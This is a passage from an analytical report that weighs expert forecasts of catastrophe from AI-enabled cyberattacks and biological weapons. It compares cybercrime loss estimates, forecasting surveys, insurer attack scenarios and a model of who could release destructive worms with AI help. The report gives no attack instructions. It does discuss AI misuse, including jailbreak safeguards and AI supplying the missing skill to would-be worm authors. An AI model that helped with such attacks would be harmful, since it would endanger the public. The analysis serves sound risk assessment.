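Their point about yearly damage is odd, because a yearly total is a reason to change the threshold only if the threshold applies to totals. It would also justify changing the threshold again, because the estimate they cite puts the cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, five times the new threshold. That estimate comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the AI governance nonprofit GovAI.

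### One disaster or five years of losses

The survey asked experts how likely each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030, without saying whether this meant harm from one event or from all events combined. Small attacks are certain to happen whether or not a large one does, so treating each level as a separate event could push the answers above the required total of 100 points. This leaves two natural ways to read the levels, as the harm from the worst single event or as the total harm over the period.

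The published comments judge catastrophe both by total annual losses and by the severity of single incidents. The panelist who compared cyberattacks to earthquakes added up losses and took the threshold to be $20 billion a year, a figure that appears nowhere on the scale. According to a comment on AI-enabled scams, which uses the same figure, losses have already passed it. By contrast, an expert rating security flaws in AI systems graded incidents one at a time, predicting "frequent substantial incidents", some severe ones, and a low but plausible chance of a catastrophic one.

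Another panelist pointed out that if losses are added up, a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would count as a catastrophe, even in a future where most people were flourishing.

Both readings are useful. A single $100 billion attack could overwhelm repair crews, insurers and hospitals at once, while the same loss spread over five years and the whole world might never cause an emergency, even though the victims would lose just as much money. Lukosiute and colleagues note that AI companies' safety policies typically focus on single events, and they worry that this overlooks harm that builds up through many small crimes. A later section covers GovAI's separate modelling of single events, for example in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*.

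### What cybercrime already costs

To judge the cumulative version, we need to know what cybercrime would cost anyway. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates that ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Their own estimate is $500 billion, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes about $200 billion that individuals lose, largely to fraud, $200 billion in losses and repair costs for businesses and other organisations, and $100 billion spent on prevention.

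The business figure shows why the interval is so wide. It starts from a British government survey in which 43 percent of firms reported a breach or attack in the past year. About 16 percent of those firms suffered a bad outcome, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Spread over all firms, that is about $726 each. The paper triples this to allow for other incidents, which it describes as a subjective judgement, and multiplies by 1.4 million British firms. It then scales the result up to the whole British economy and multiplies by 32 to cover the world. The survey's cost data came from fewer than 80 large businesses, so the average could depend heavily on whether they included one giant company.

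At $500 billion a year, cybercrime would cost $2.5 trillion over five years, 25 times the survey's threshold. The bottom of the interval gives a five-year total of $500 billion, which is still five times the threshold. If every cybercrime counted toward the total, a cumulative catastrophe would be practically certain, and a probability of 12 percent would be far too low.

It is more useful to ask how much AI adds to losses from cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20 percent increase in cybercrime would add $100 billion in a single year, and that an average increase of 4 percent would add the same amount over five years. If only business losses count ($200 billion, excluding scams on individuals), the five-year increase would have to average 10 percent. Lukosiute and colleagues think increases of about this size could come from making existing kinds of attack more efficient,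 without any new AI capabilities.

### How much of the loss comes from AI

Suppose criminals use AI in crimes that account for 40 percent of the $500 billion lost to cybercrime each year, but losses would have been $485 billion without AI. (The 40 percent and the $485 billion are invented.) Counting every loss in which AI played a part gives $200 billion a year, or $1 trillion over five years. Counting only the losses AI added gives $15 billion a year, or $75 billion over five years, which is below the threshold.

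A panelist rating a different risk raised this ambiguity, asking whether the survey meant absolute harm or "a causal contrast with some non-AI status quo". The published materials don't make clear which was meant. The second reading better fits the idea of a risk from AI, but harm defined that way is much harder to measure. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that existing data are too incomplete and ambiguous to reveal incremental increases caused by AI. They suggest watching for indirect signs, such as AI-generated code in malware, and having a standing panel of specialists interpret them together.

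Forecasts offer another way to make the comparison. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the cybercrime losses that people would report to the FBI if AI progressed slowly, and if it progressed rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts gave figures for 2026, 2028 and 2031. Drawing straight lines between their median forecasts fills in the missing years:

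| Year | Slow progress ($ billion) | Rapid progress ($ billion) | Difference ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25.0 | 31.0 | 6.0 |
| 2027 (interpolated) | 30.0 | 40.5 | 10.5 |
| 2028 | 35.0 | 50.0 | 15.0 |
| 2029 (interpolated) | 38.7 | 56.7 | 18.0 |
| 2030 (interpolated) | 42.3 | 63.3 | 21.0 |
| Total | 171.0 | 241.5 | 70.5 |

Both totals exceed $100 billion, but the difference between them is smaller than that. Someone who counts all reported losses would consider a catastrophe likely even if AI progress is slow, while someone who counts only the losses added by faster progress would say the median forecasts fall short of a catastrophe.

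That difference leaves out many losses, because the FBI's figures come mostly from American victims, and only from those who file a report. To estimate worldwide losses, Lukosiute and colleagues multiply the figures by 3.8, because the world economy is 3.8 times the size of America's, and then by ten, because they assume victims report a tenth of cybercrime. The same steps would raise the $70 billion difference to about $2.7 trillion. Even if victims reported 90 percent of cybercrime, the difference would be about $300 billion.

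But much of this money has little to do with cyberattacks in the survey's sense. Morris reports in *FBI Cybercrime Report Reveals $20.8 Billion Lost in 2025* that a small set of fraud types accounts for most of the losses, and the survey treats fraud as a separate category. Data breaches at businesses made up $364 million of the $16.6 billion that victims reported in 2024, or about 2 percent. Two percent of $2.7 trillion is $54 billion, which is below the threshold again. This count is too narrow, because data breaches are only one kind of attack. Criminals also commit a good deal of fraud with data stolen in breaches, so some fraud losses are delayed losses from cyberattacks.

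Both scenarios also include AI, so the difference between them measures only the effect of faster progress. The effect of having AI at all could be much larger. The scenarios don't differ in how hard governments and companies try to prevent harm, so the forecasts can't show what pragmatic mitigations would achieve. Medians also leave out the worst cases. With rapid progress, the experts saw a one-in-four chance that reported losses would reach $93 billion or more in 2031.

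### What a few unusual answers can do to the average

If a tenth of the 84 experts, about eight people, added up five years of losses and gave catastrophe an 80 percent chance, while the rest imagined a single event and gave it 4.4 percent, the average would be about 12 percent (0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 4.4), but the median would be 4.4 percent. Those eight or so experts would have nearly tripled the published figure by reading the question differently.

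This would also distort the apparent effect of mitigation. People who count cumulative losses have less reason to change their answer, because cutting $300 billion of losses by 43 percent still leaves $171 billion. If that tenth of the panel said 80 percent in both scenarios, the other experts' average must have fallen from about 14 percent to 4.4 percent to produce the panel's averages of 21 and 12. On average, those other experts would then have expected pragmatic mitigations to remove about 70 percent of the risk, compared with the 43 percent that the full panel's averages suggest.

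Nobody has shown that this happened. Some experts could also have made the opposite error, taking "economic collapse" literally and giving lower figures than they would have for a $100 billion loss. A reader can check the public data for a cluster of very high answers, but couldn't tell from the numbers alone whether those experts were adding up losses or expecting a war.

### Three versions of the ten percent claim

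The claim that the residual risk is above ten percent is easier to test when split into three versions. Each assumes pragmatic mitigations, covers the period to September 2030, and counts only harm that would not have happened without AI.

1. There is more than a ten percent chance that attacks using AI will kill over a million people.
2. There is more than a ten percent chance that a single attack using AI, including everything that spreads from it, will cause over $100 billion of loss.
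3. There is more than a ten percent chance that AI will add over $100 billion in total to the world's losses from cyberattacks.

The third version is the easiest to defend because it requires an average increase of only about 10 percent in business losses. The main reason to doubt it is that AI also helps defenders. Lukosiute and colleagues think AI's net effect on cybercrime could even be beneficial, though they expect small firms, hospitals and poorer countries to benefit less than large companies. Anyone who accepts the third version should therefore say whether the $100 billion is the losses AI adds by helping attackers or those losses minus the ones it prevents.

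Accepting the third version doesn't commit anyone to the other two, though accepting either of those comes closer to implying the third. An attack that killed a million people would almost certainly cost more than $100 billion, so a consistent forecaster should usually give the first version a lower probability than the second. The survey's definition is broader than either because it also includes blackouts and the collapse of rights or democracy. An expert who gave 12 percent for all of that together should have given less than 12 percent for a million deaths, perhaps much less.

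## How other forecasts compare and how accurate forecasters have been

Nobody else has forecast exactly the catastrophe that Saeri and colleagues asked about, but several groups have forecast similar events. Most of their estimates fall below 12 percent when converted to a five-year period, and those above 12 percent count events with far fewer deaths. The estimates differ partly because people were forecasting different events and partly because they disagree about the danger.

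### Human-caused epidemics

The most detailed estimates concern biology. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports how 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

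The experts also considered a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus. Their median for that world was 1.25 percent, and it fell to 0.4 percent when they assumed three safeguards:

- a requirement that developers keep the parameters of frontier models private
- protection against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards
- laws in major economies making DNA suppliers screen both customers and orders.

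If the risk *p* is the same every year, the five-year risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. Yearly risks of 0.3, 1.5 and 0.4 percent become about 1.5, 7.3 and 2.0 percent over five years, and the 1.25 percent becomes 6.1 percent. The safeguards therefore removed about two thirds of the risk, more than the 43 percent implied by the Delphi panel's averages. Cutting the panel's 21 percent by two thirds would leave about 7 percent. But screening DNA orders doesn't prevent cyberattacks, and a ban on open-weight frontier models may go well beyond what many panelists considered pragmatic.

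The 2.0 percent is also not directly comparable to the 12 percent, because it includes accidental releases from laboratories and uses a threshold of 100,000 deaths rather than the survey's million. Most of that risk would exist without AI. With the safeguards in place, AI adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to the experts' baseline, or about half a percentage point over five years.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, examined a narrower danger, epidemics deliberately started by one person or a very small group. Righetti estimated that, without further mitigations, the yearly risk would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if AI became good at coaching people through both the laboratory work and the planning. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were a little lower, rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Over five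 years, the risk with stronger AI would be about 5 percent by Righetti's estimate and 3 percent by the reviewers'. Righetti's central estimate for the death toll of such an epidemic is 2.5 million, so many of these events would pass the survey's threshold. The risk estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 0.15 to 13 percent per year with stronger AI.

### Catastrophes caused by AI

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) used the same death threshold as the Delphi study. In October 2024, seven of its members estimated the chance that various dangers would directly kill more than a million people within a single year during the next decade. They gave AI 10 percent and biological weapons 2.2 percent. If the risk is spread evenly over the decade, the AI estimate is equivalent to about 5 percent over five years. That estimate covers more than misuse, since some of the forecasters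 counted AI takeovers and wars fought with AI, but it leaves out purely financial disasters.

Six of the seven forecasters answered the AI question, with estimates of 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 percent. The forecaster at 40 percent gave a 40 percent chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70 percent chance of a million deaths if it arrived, and a 20 percent chance of a million deaths if it did not (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2). Samotsvety combined the six estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which limits the effect of a few high answers. Their plain average is 17 percent. The Delphi study's 12 percent is a plain average, so some of the difference between it and other forecasts may come from the averaging method.

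The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in May and June 2026 about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance of happening by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the general public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of the chance by 2031, about 16 percent for experts and 18 percent for superforecasters.

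This forecast is the best outside check on the 12 percent, because it also counts any single AI-driven event that kills a million people or costs $100 billion. For weapons and cyberattacks alone to reach 12 percent, about three quarters of the experts' 16 percent would have to come from attacks that meet the survey's threshold, which is the same for losses but far higher for deaths. That is hard to believe when 50 deaths are enough to count in the forecast. The forecasters also ranked errors in infrastructure systems among the most likely causes, above deliberate weaponisation. The check doesn't work for anyone who added up five years of losses from many attacks, or who was thinking of blackouts or the collapse of democracy.

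The same panel estimated the chance by 2030 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 0.08 percent if AI progressed slowly and 1 percent if it progressed rapidly.

The Delphi panel had few members from government. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American practitioners, 87 percent of whom were serving or had served in the US government. The survey was done for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of the respondents, 26 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. The institute reports that 40 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance, so the typical answer was below 5 percent. The forecast period was about five times as long as the Delphi study's.

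The respondents took these risks seriously. In the same survey, 72 percent ranked misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among the top three threats from AI to national security. Of the 56 who gave usable answers about both the risk and the highest level society should accept, 61 percent put the risk at or above their own limit. However, the survey's respondents were recruited through professional networks, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that people who see AI as an important policy issue may be overrepresented.

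Older forecasts of extreme outcomes are lower still. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.8 percent, while biorisk experts put it at 3 percent. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey.

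Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for AI catastrophes by 2030, and note that these are for catastrophes that kill about 800 million people, not one million. They describe their own results as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose standard for judging whether a risk exceeds ten percent, since a forecast of 1.2 percent would count as consistent with one of 12 percent.

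Public forecasting sites have hosted questions about smaller cyberattacks. On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The community gave this a 1 percent chance, and it didn't happen.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) set a much lower threshold. An attack on a G20 country's critical infrastructure counted if it caused a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million, and if credible reports linked it to both AI and a state. No attack had met these conditions by July 2026. The crowd's final forecast was 4 percent, but this is weak evidence of the forecasters' skill because they could keep updating until the question closed. The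 question also excluded attacks by criminals, who carry out many of the attacks on hospitals and companies.

| Event | Threshold | Horizon | Forecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, with pragmatic mitigations | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | 2025–2030 | Up to 84 specialists (mean) | 12% |
| Human-caused epidemic: baseline | 100,000 deaths | Five years (converted) | 46 experts (median) | 1.5% |
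| The same, if AI matches top virologists on a test | 100,000 deaths | Five years (converted) | 46 experts (median) | 7.3% |
| The same, if AI helps novices make a virus but safeguards are in place | 100,000 deaths | Five years (converted) | 46 experts (median) | 2.0% |
| Epidemic started by a lone attacker, with stronger AI | An epidemic takes hold | Five years (converted) | Righetti; 11 reviewers (median) | 5%; 3% |
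| AI catastrophe | 1 million deaths in a year | 2024–2034 | Six Samotsvety forecasters | 10% |
| Biological weapons | 1 million deaths in a year | 2024–2034 | Three Samotsvety forecasters | 2.2% |
| AI-driven harm event | 50 deaths or $100 billion | By 2031 (derived) | Forecasting Research Institute panel: experts; superforecasters | 16%; 18% |
| AI catastrophe | A tenth of humanity | By 2030 | The same panel's experts: slow progress; rapid progress | 0.08%; 1% |
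| AI-caused catastrophe | 10 million deaths | By 2050 | 111 security practitioners | 26% of them gave 10% or more |
| Engineered pathogen | A tenth of humanity | By 2100 | 2022 tournament: biorisk experts; superforecasters | 3%; 0.8% |
| AI cyberattack on infrastructure | $1 billion | Before 2025 | 84 Metaculus forecasters | 1%; did not happen |
| State cyberattack using AI | Two-hour outage or $1 million | December 2025 to July 2026 | 67 RAND forecasters | 4%; did not happen |

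Most of these forecasts don't assume any particular policy. The forecasters had to guess what governments and companies would do, so their figures should lie between those for the Delphi study's two scenarios. The Institute's 2026 panel, for instance, gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as restricting a release, because the models had already been released, but it suggests that governments may act sooner than the median forecaster expected.

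### What forecasters expected from a laboratory trial

Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to check because catastrophes are rare, but a 2025 laboratory trial made it possible to test some of the beliefs behind them. The nonprofit Active Site measured whether AI helped novices with three core laboratory tasks involved in making a virus (a later section covers the trial). Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

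| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no statistically significant difference. Superforecasters came closest, though even they expected the rate to double.

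Most of the virologists' error had little to do with AI. They thought 30 percent of novices would succeed using only the internet, more than four times the actual rate. Perhaps experienced virologists forget how hard the work is for a beginner. If so, specialists could overstate the danger from unskilled attackers even when they judge AI correctly.

The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues found that none of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. When they resampled the answers, superforecasters still came closest and virologists furthest in more than three quarters of the runs. The results also come from only one trial, so they are weak evidence for ranking professions.

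The 77 forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage, again counting accidents. Their median was 0.3 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The 15 who had predicted the trial best (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts) had a median of 0.18 percent.

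Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged, and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, or from about 1.5 to 1.0 percent over five years. Among the 15 best predictors, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent. The answers also moved closer together.

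So a result that surprised most of the forecasters changed their view of the overall danger only slightly. This is reasonable if they thought other things mattered more, such as how many people want to cause an outbreak, or if they expected later models to do better than the mid-2025 models used in the trial.

Parry and colleagues also asked what a repeat of the trial with newer models would imply. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median outbreak risk would be 0.7 percent a year, or about 3.5 percent over five years. If half succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3 percent a year, or about 6.3 percent over five years. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid getting caught. Most forecasters didn't expect such gains soon. The median prediction for success with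 AI was 7 percent in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030.

This survey's forecast is puzzling given the earlier biorisk study. In that study, the median expert said the yearly risk would be 1.5 percent if AI matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. This survey came after that result, yet its forecasters still gave 0.3 percent.

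They were different people, and some may not have heard about o3. People may also exaggerate how much a future test score would worry them, then find reasons to discount it when it arrives. Discounting it may be justified, since the trial suggests that in mid-2025 models with excellent test scores did not help much with lab work. Either way, we don't know whether experts hold the 7.3 percent forecast in the table now that its condition has been met.

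### Experts and superforecasters

There are good reasons to think the Delphi panel's figures are too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that worried people may be more likely to volunteer for such a survey, and that experts may worry most about their own field. The virologists' result is a small example of specialist knowledge failing to produce good forecasts.

The panel's other answers also raise doubts about its estimate for weapons and cyberattacks. The panel's average estimate for each of the 24 risks was at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe after mitigation, including for exposure to toxic content and AI systems that perform unequally for different groups. People asked to spread 100 points over five categories may put a few in each, regardless of what the categories mean. If that habit added three points to the average for weapons and cyberattacks, the corrected figure would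 be 9 percent.

Specialists have given similar warnings before. Righetti cites a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar in which experts estimated a 50 percent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. No terrorist attack with such weapons caused mass deaths in that time. Small chemical attacks occurred, so whether the experts were wrong depends on the size of attack they had in mind.

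The main argument against relying on superforecasters is that they have badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasts from the 2022 tournament with events, and found that both superforecasters and experts expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, with superforecasters further off. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across that and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for experts.

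Forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on the speed of AI progress. The 2026 panel's experts put the risk of losing a tenth of humanity by 2030 about twelve times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. A superforecaster who wrongly expects slow progress could therefore give a figure many times too low, even after reasoning carefully about everything else.

Superforecasters did better on other subjects, and over all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. The tournament found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. These results are therefore not a reason to prefer the low estimates because superforecasters made them, or the high ones because experts were less surprised by AI.

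Forecasters who worry about AI can also underestimate its abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined predictions by 421 people, three quarters of whom saw more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. They were nearly right about several benchmarks and somewhat overestimated progress on one for programming. But they expected the best AI to score 62 percent on a set of professional cybersecurity tasks by the end of 2025, and it scored 82 percent. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did.

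Those two misses are in the areas that matter most here, and both suggest that forecasts made before 2026 underestimated AI capabilities. In the trial, however, AI helped novices less than people expected. One explanation for both results is that forecasters underestimate how well AI will do on tests but overestimate how much it will help people with physical tasks. If so, we should raise estimates for cyberattacks more than for biological weapons, because a cyberattack needs much less physical work.

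Superforecasters have given lower figures than experts for some risks and higher figures for others. In the 2022 tournament, their median probability of human extinction from an engineered pathogen was 0.01 percent, compared with 1 percent for biorisk experts. For a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity, their median was about a quarter of the experts'. The superforecasters gave higher figures for bioweapons killing more than 100,000 people. Williams reports that they expected 0.15 such events from states and 0.038 from other attackers by 2050, while the experts' median was zero. In the 2025 biorisk study the two groups roughly agreed, and in the 2026 panel the superforecasters gave the higher chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage.

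The gap between the groups seems to grow with the size of the disaster. The Delphi study's threshold is far lower than the tournament's, which was a tenth of humanity, so a panel of superforecasters might have given a figure below 12 percent, but probably not a hundred times lower.

### Definitions and real disagreement

Much of the spread in the table would remain even if the forecasters agreed about the risks, because the forecasts measure different things. The same person could, without contradiction, give a 16 percent chance to an event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, 5 percent to one that kills a million people, and 1 percent to one that kills a tenth of humanity. The forecasts' time horizons also differ by decades, some forecasts count accidents or wars, and the Delphi study reports a mean while most of the others report medians.

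Some of the disagreement remains, however, even when forecasters answer the same question. The six Samotsvety forecasters used the same threshold, and their estimates ranged from 1 to 40 percent. They differed over whether superintelligence would arrive within the decade and how dangerous it would be. Biorisk experts and superforecasters also still disagreed about engineered pathogens after months of discussion. The outbreak forecasts around the trial converged once people had seen its results and one another's answers. Evidence may therefore be able to settle part of such disputes, though people can also converge by copying the group.

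The outside forecasts suggest that biological weapons account for only a small share of the panel's 12 percent. Suppose the five-year biological risk with safeguards is 2 percent, a high estimate for weapons because it includes accidents and smaller epidemics. If the routes to catastrophe are independent, all the others together must then contribute about 10 percent to reach the panel's total (1 − 0.88/0.98). Cyberattacks are the obvious candidate because they can pass the threshold through financial loss alone. But none of the forecasts in the table isolates the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack. The closest is the Metaculus question, which used a threshold of only $1 billion.

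## Whether AI makes a catastrophic cyberattack likely

Estimating the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack requires combining forecasts of smaller attacks with insurers' disaster scenarios, then checking the result against what attackers have done with AI so far.

### How one attack could cost $100 billion

A cyberattack becomes very expensive when it stops many organisations from working at once and they recover slowly. Ransoms and stolen money add much less to the cost. In 2019, the London insurance market Lloyd's published scenarios in which a worm (malicious software that spreads by itself between computers) locks files at 250,000 to 613,000 companies. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a modelled global cost of $85 billion to $193 billion. Ransoms make up only $1 billion to $2 billion of that. Most of the rest is lost output at the victims and at firms that trade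 with them.

An attack could also do great damage by disabling a supplier that many organisations share, or by cutting off power, communications or payments for a long time. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* compares six scenarios for the United States, using a model that treats the economy as a network of industries that need one another's output. The researchers choose how much of each industry the attack shuts down and how quickly it recovers, and the model calculates the losses that spread to the rest of the economy. Lloyd's (2023) modelled a much larger disaster, in which an attack on a major payments system disrupts business around the world, and Infosecurity Magazine gives the range of losses.

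| Scenario | Area | Modelled loss |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of a major cloud provider | US | $0.5–1.3 billion |
| Loss of internet backbone services | US | $1.5 billion |
| Shutdown of city government systems | US | $23 billion |
| Extortion through industrial control systems | US | $12–35 billion |
| Attack on several industries at once | US | $24–47 billion |
| Attack on hospitals | US | $6–62 billion |
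| File-locking worm | World | $85–193 billion |
| Attack on a payments system | World, over five years | $3.5 trillion (range $2.2–16 trillion) |

Eling's figures are all below $100 billion, but they cover only the United States. The world economy is about 3.8 times the size of America's, so an attack that did proportional damage everywhere could cost up to $236 billion if it hit hospitals and up to $179 billion if it hit several industries. A worldwide attack would be much harder to carry out than a national one, because hospitals in different countries use different software, suppliers and networks.

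Speed of recovery is the main reason why the hospital estimate has a tenfold range and why the failure of a major cloud provider costs only about $1 billion. Working backups could therefore keep the harm from even a very large attack below the threshold.

The payments scenario has by far the largest losses in the table. America's share alone is $1.1 trillion, more than 23 times Eling's highest figure for an attack on several industries. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that the researchers gave the scenario a probability of roughly 3.3 percent, or once in 30 years. If that is a yearly probability, the chance over five years is more than 15 percent, which would put the risk of a $100 billion attack above ten percent before accounting for AI.

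That figure is weak evidence. Insurers use such scenarios to test whether they could pay the claims, so the size of the loss matters more to them than the exact probability. The Record describes the scenario as unlikely and reports that British government research also found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely. The scenario's loss is 35 times the survey's threshold, which no cyberattack on record has reached.

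States that could cause long outages also have reasons to limit them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) includes a scenario in which a state cuts power to about a million American customers. The attacker wants to cause billions of dollars of direct losses but avoids damage that would make retaliation certain.

### Who could release a worm, and who would want to

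Researchers have studied worms in more detail than any other way a cyberattack could cause $100 billion in damage. In a 2026 GovAI study, Halstead and Righetti estimate how much AI could add to the economic damage from worms that destroy or lock data.

They base their estimates on two worms from 2017, WannaCry, which they think cost about $1 billion, and NotPetya, at about $10 billion. They distrust the much larger figures for earlier worms. Estimates for SoBig at a single congressional hearing in 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. If they are right, the costliest worm on record cost about a tenth of $100 billion, whereas SoBig's published cost is more than half of it.

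They model whether each kind of attacker would release such a worm, whether they could build it, and how much damage it would do. The hardest part to build is a rare kind of attack code that mostly governments and specialised firms have been able to write. The table shows the median answers of four cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters about attackers who get no further help from AI.

| Attacker | At least one would attack within a year if able (experts; superforecasters) | A typical one could write the attack code in a year (experts; superforecasters) |
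|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 90%; 99% | 0%; 0% |
| Individual professional | 85%; 99% | 0%; 0.5% |
| Team of ten experienced hackers | 60%; 90% | 1%; 25% |
| State-level team of 100 | 57%; 18% | 27%; 70% |
| State-level team of 1,000 | 35%; 5% | 94%; 95% |

The argument that few people both can and want to cause a catastrophe is weaker for worms than for biological weapons. Respondents thought there were about a million hobbyist hackers, and at least one person in a million will probably be reckless enough to release a worm. From 1998 to 2005, when computers were easier to attack, individuals regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of machines. Most people who can build a worm now wouldn't release it, and those who would are mostly stopped by a lack of skill, which AI could supply.

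Governments and criminal gangs have better reasons to hold back from a catastrophic cyberattack. A state can't control where a worm spreads, so the state may damage its own economy or an ally's. It also risks retaliation and uses up attack code that it could have kept for spying. A gang risks attracting police attention in several countries. The criminals behind the Conficker worm of 2008 found it "too hot to use" after it spread much further than they intended.

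Worms are also a poor way to steal. WannaCry earned its North Korean creators about $250,000 in ransoms. In February 2025, North Korean hackers took $1.5 billion from one cryptocurrency exchange, according to *Who Pays?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The answers come from very few people and differ most for attackers in the middle of the table. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that any ten-person team would attack at 4 percent, while the survey medians were 60 and 90 percent. This disagreement would matter less if AI gave hobbyists the skill to build worms, because everyone expects some hobbyists to be willing to attack.

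### From $10 billion to $100 billion

Halstead and Righetti also ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which they asked experts and superforecasters how likely a worm was to cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. They then asked respondents to imagine that an open-weight AI model without safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the attack code in three months of full-time work. Each round had 17 to 21 respondents.

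The experts' median rose 3.5-fold, from about 12 percent to 41 percent, and the superforecasters' median rose threefold, from about 5 percent to 15 percent.

A worm that caused $10 billion in damage would reach only a tenth of the survey's $100 billion threshold for catastrophe. Halstead and Righetti think that threshold is close to the most damage a worm could do, and they settle on about $150 billion as a rough upper bound. Their simple extrapolations from the 2017 attacks ranged from $6 billion to more than $3 trillion, but they doubt the highest figures because defenders would disconnect machines as the worm spread and security software has improved since 2017. A company that has already stopped work also loses little more when the worm reaches its remaining computers.

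Nobody asked the respondents what share of worms causing $10 billion in damage would reach $100 billion, so the next table uses three possible shares. It includes only the risk that AI adds (about 29 percentage points a year by the experts' estimate and 10 by the superforecasters') and holds that risk constant for the roughly four years left until September 2030.

| Share of $10 billion worms that reach $100 billion | Four-year risk, from experts' median | Four-year risk, from superforecasters' median |
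|---|---|---|
| One in twenty | 6% | 2% |
| One in ten | 11% | 4% |
| One in five | 21% | 8% |

The share of such worms that would cost more than $100 billion is probably nearer the low end. If their losses followed a lognormal distribution, with nine in ten between $10 billion and $100 billion, one in twenty would cost more than $100 billion. If the top of that range were $150 billion instead, about one in eight would. Someone who trusts the experts could therefore arrive at an estimate slightly above ten percent, while someone who trusts the superforecasters would arrive at one well below that.

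These are also risks without safeguards. The Delphi panel's 43 percent cut would bring the experts' 11 percent down to about 6.

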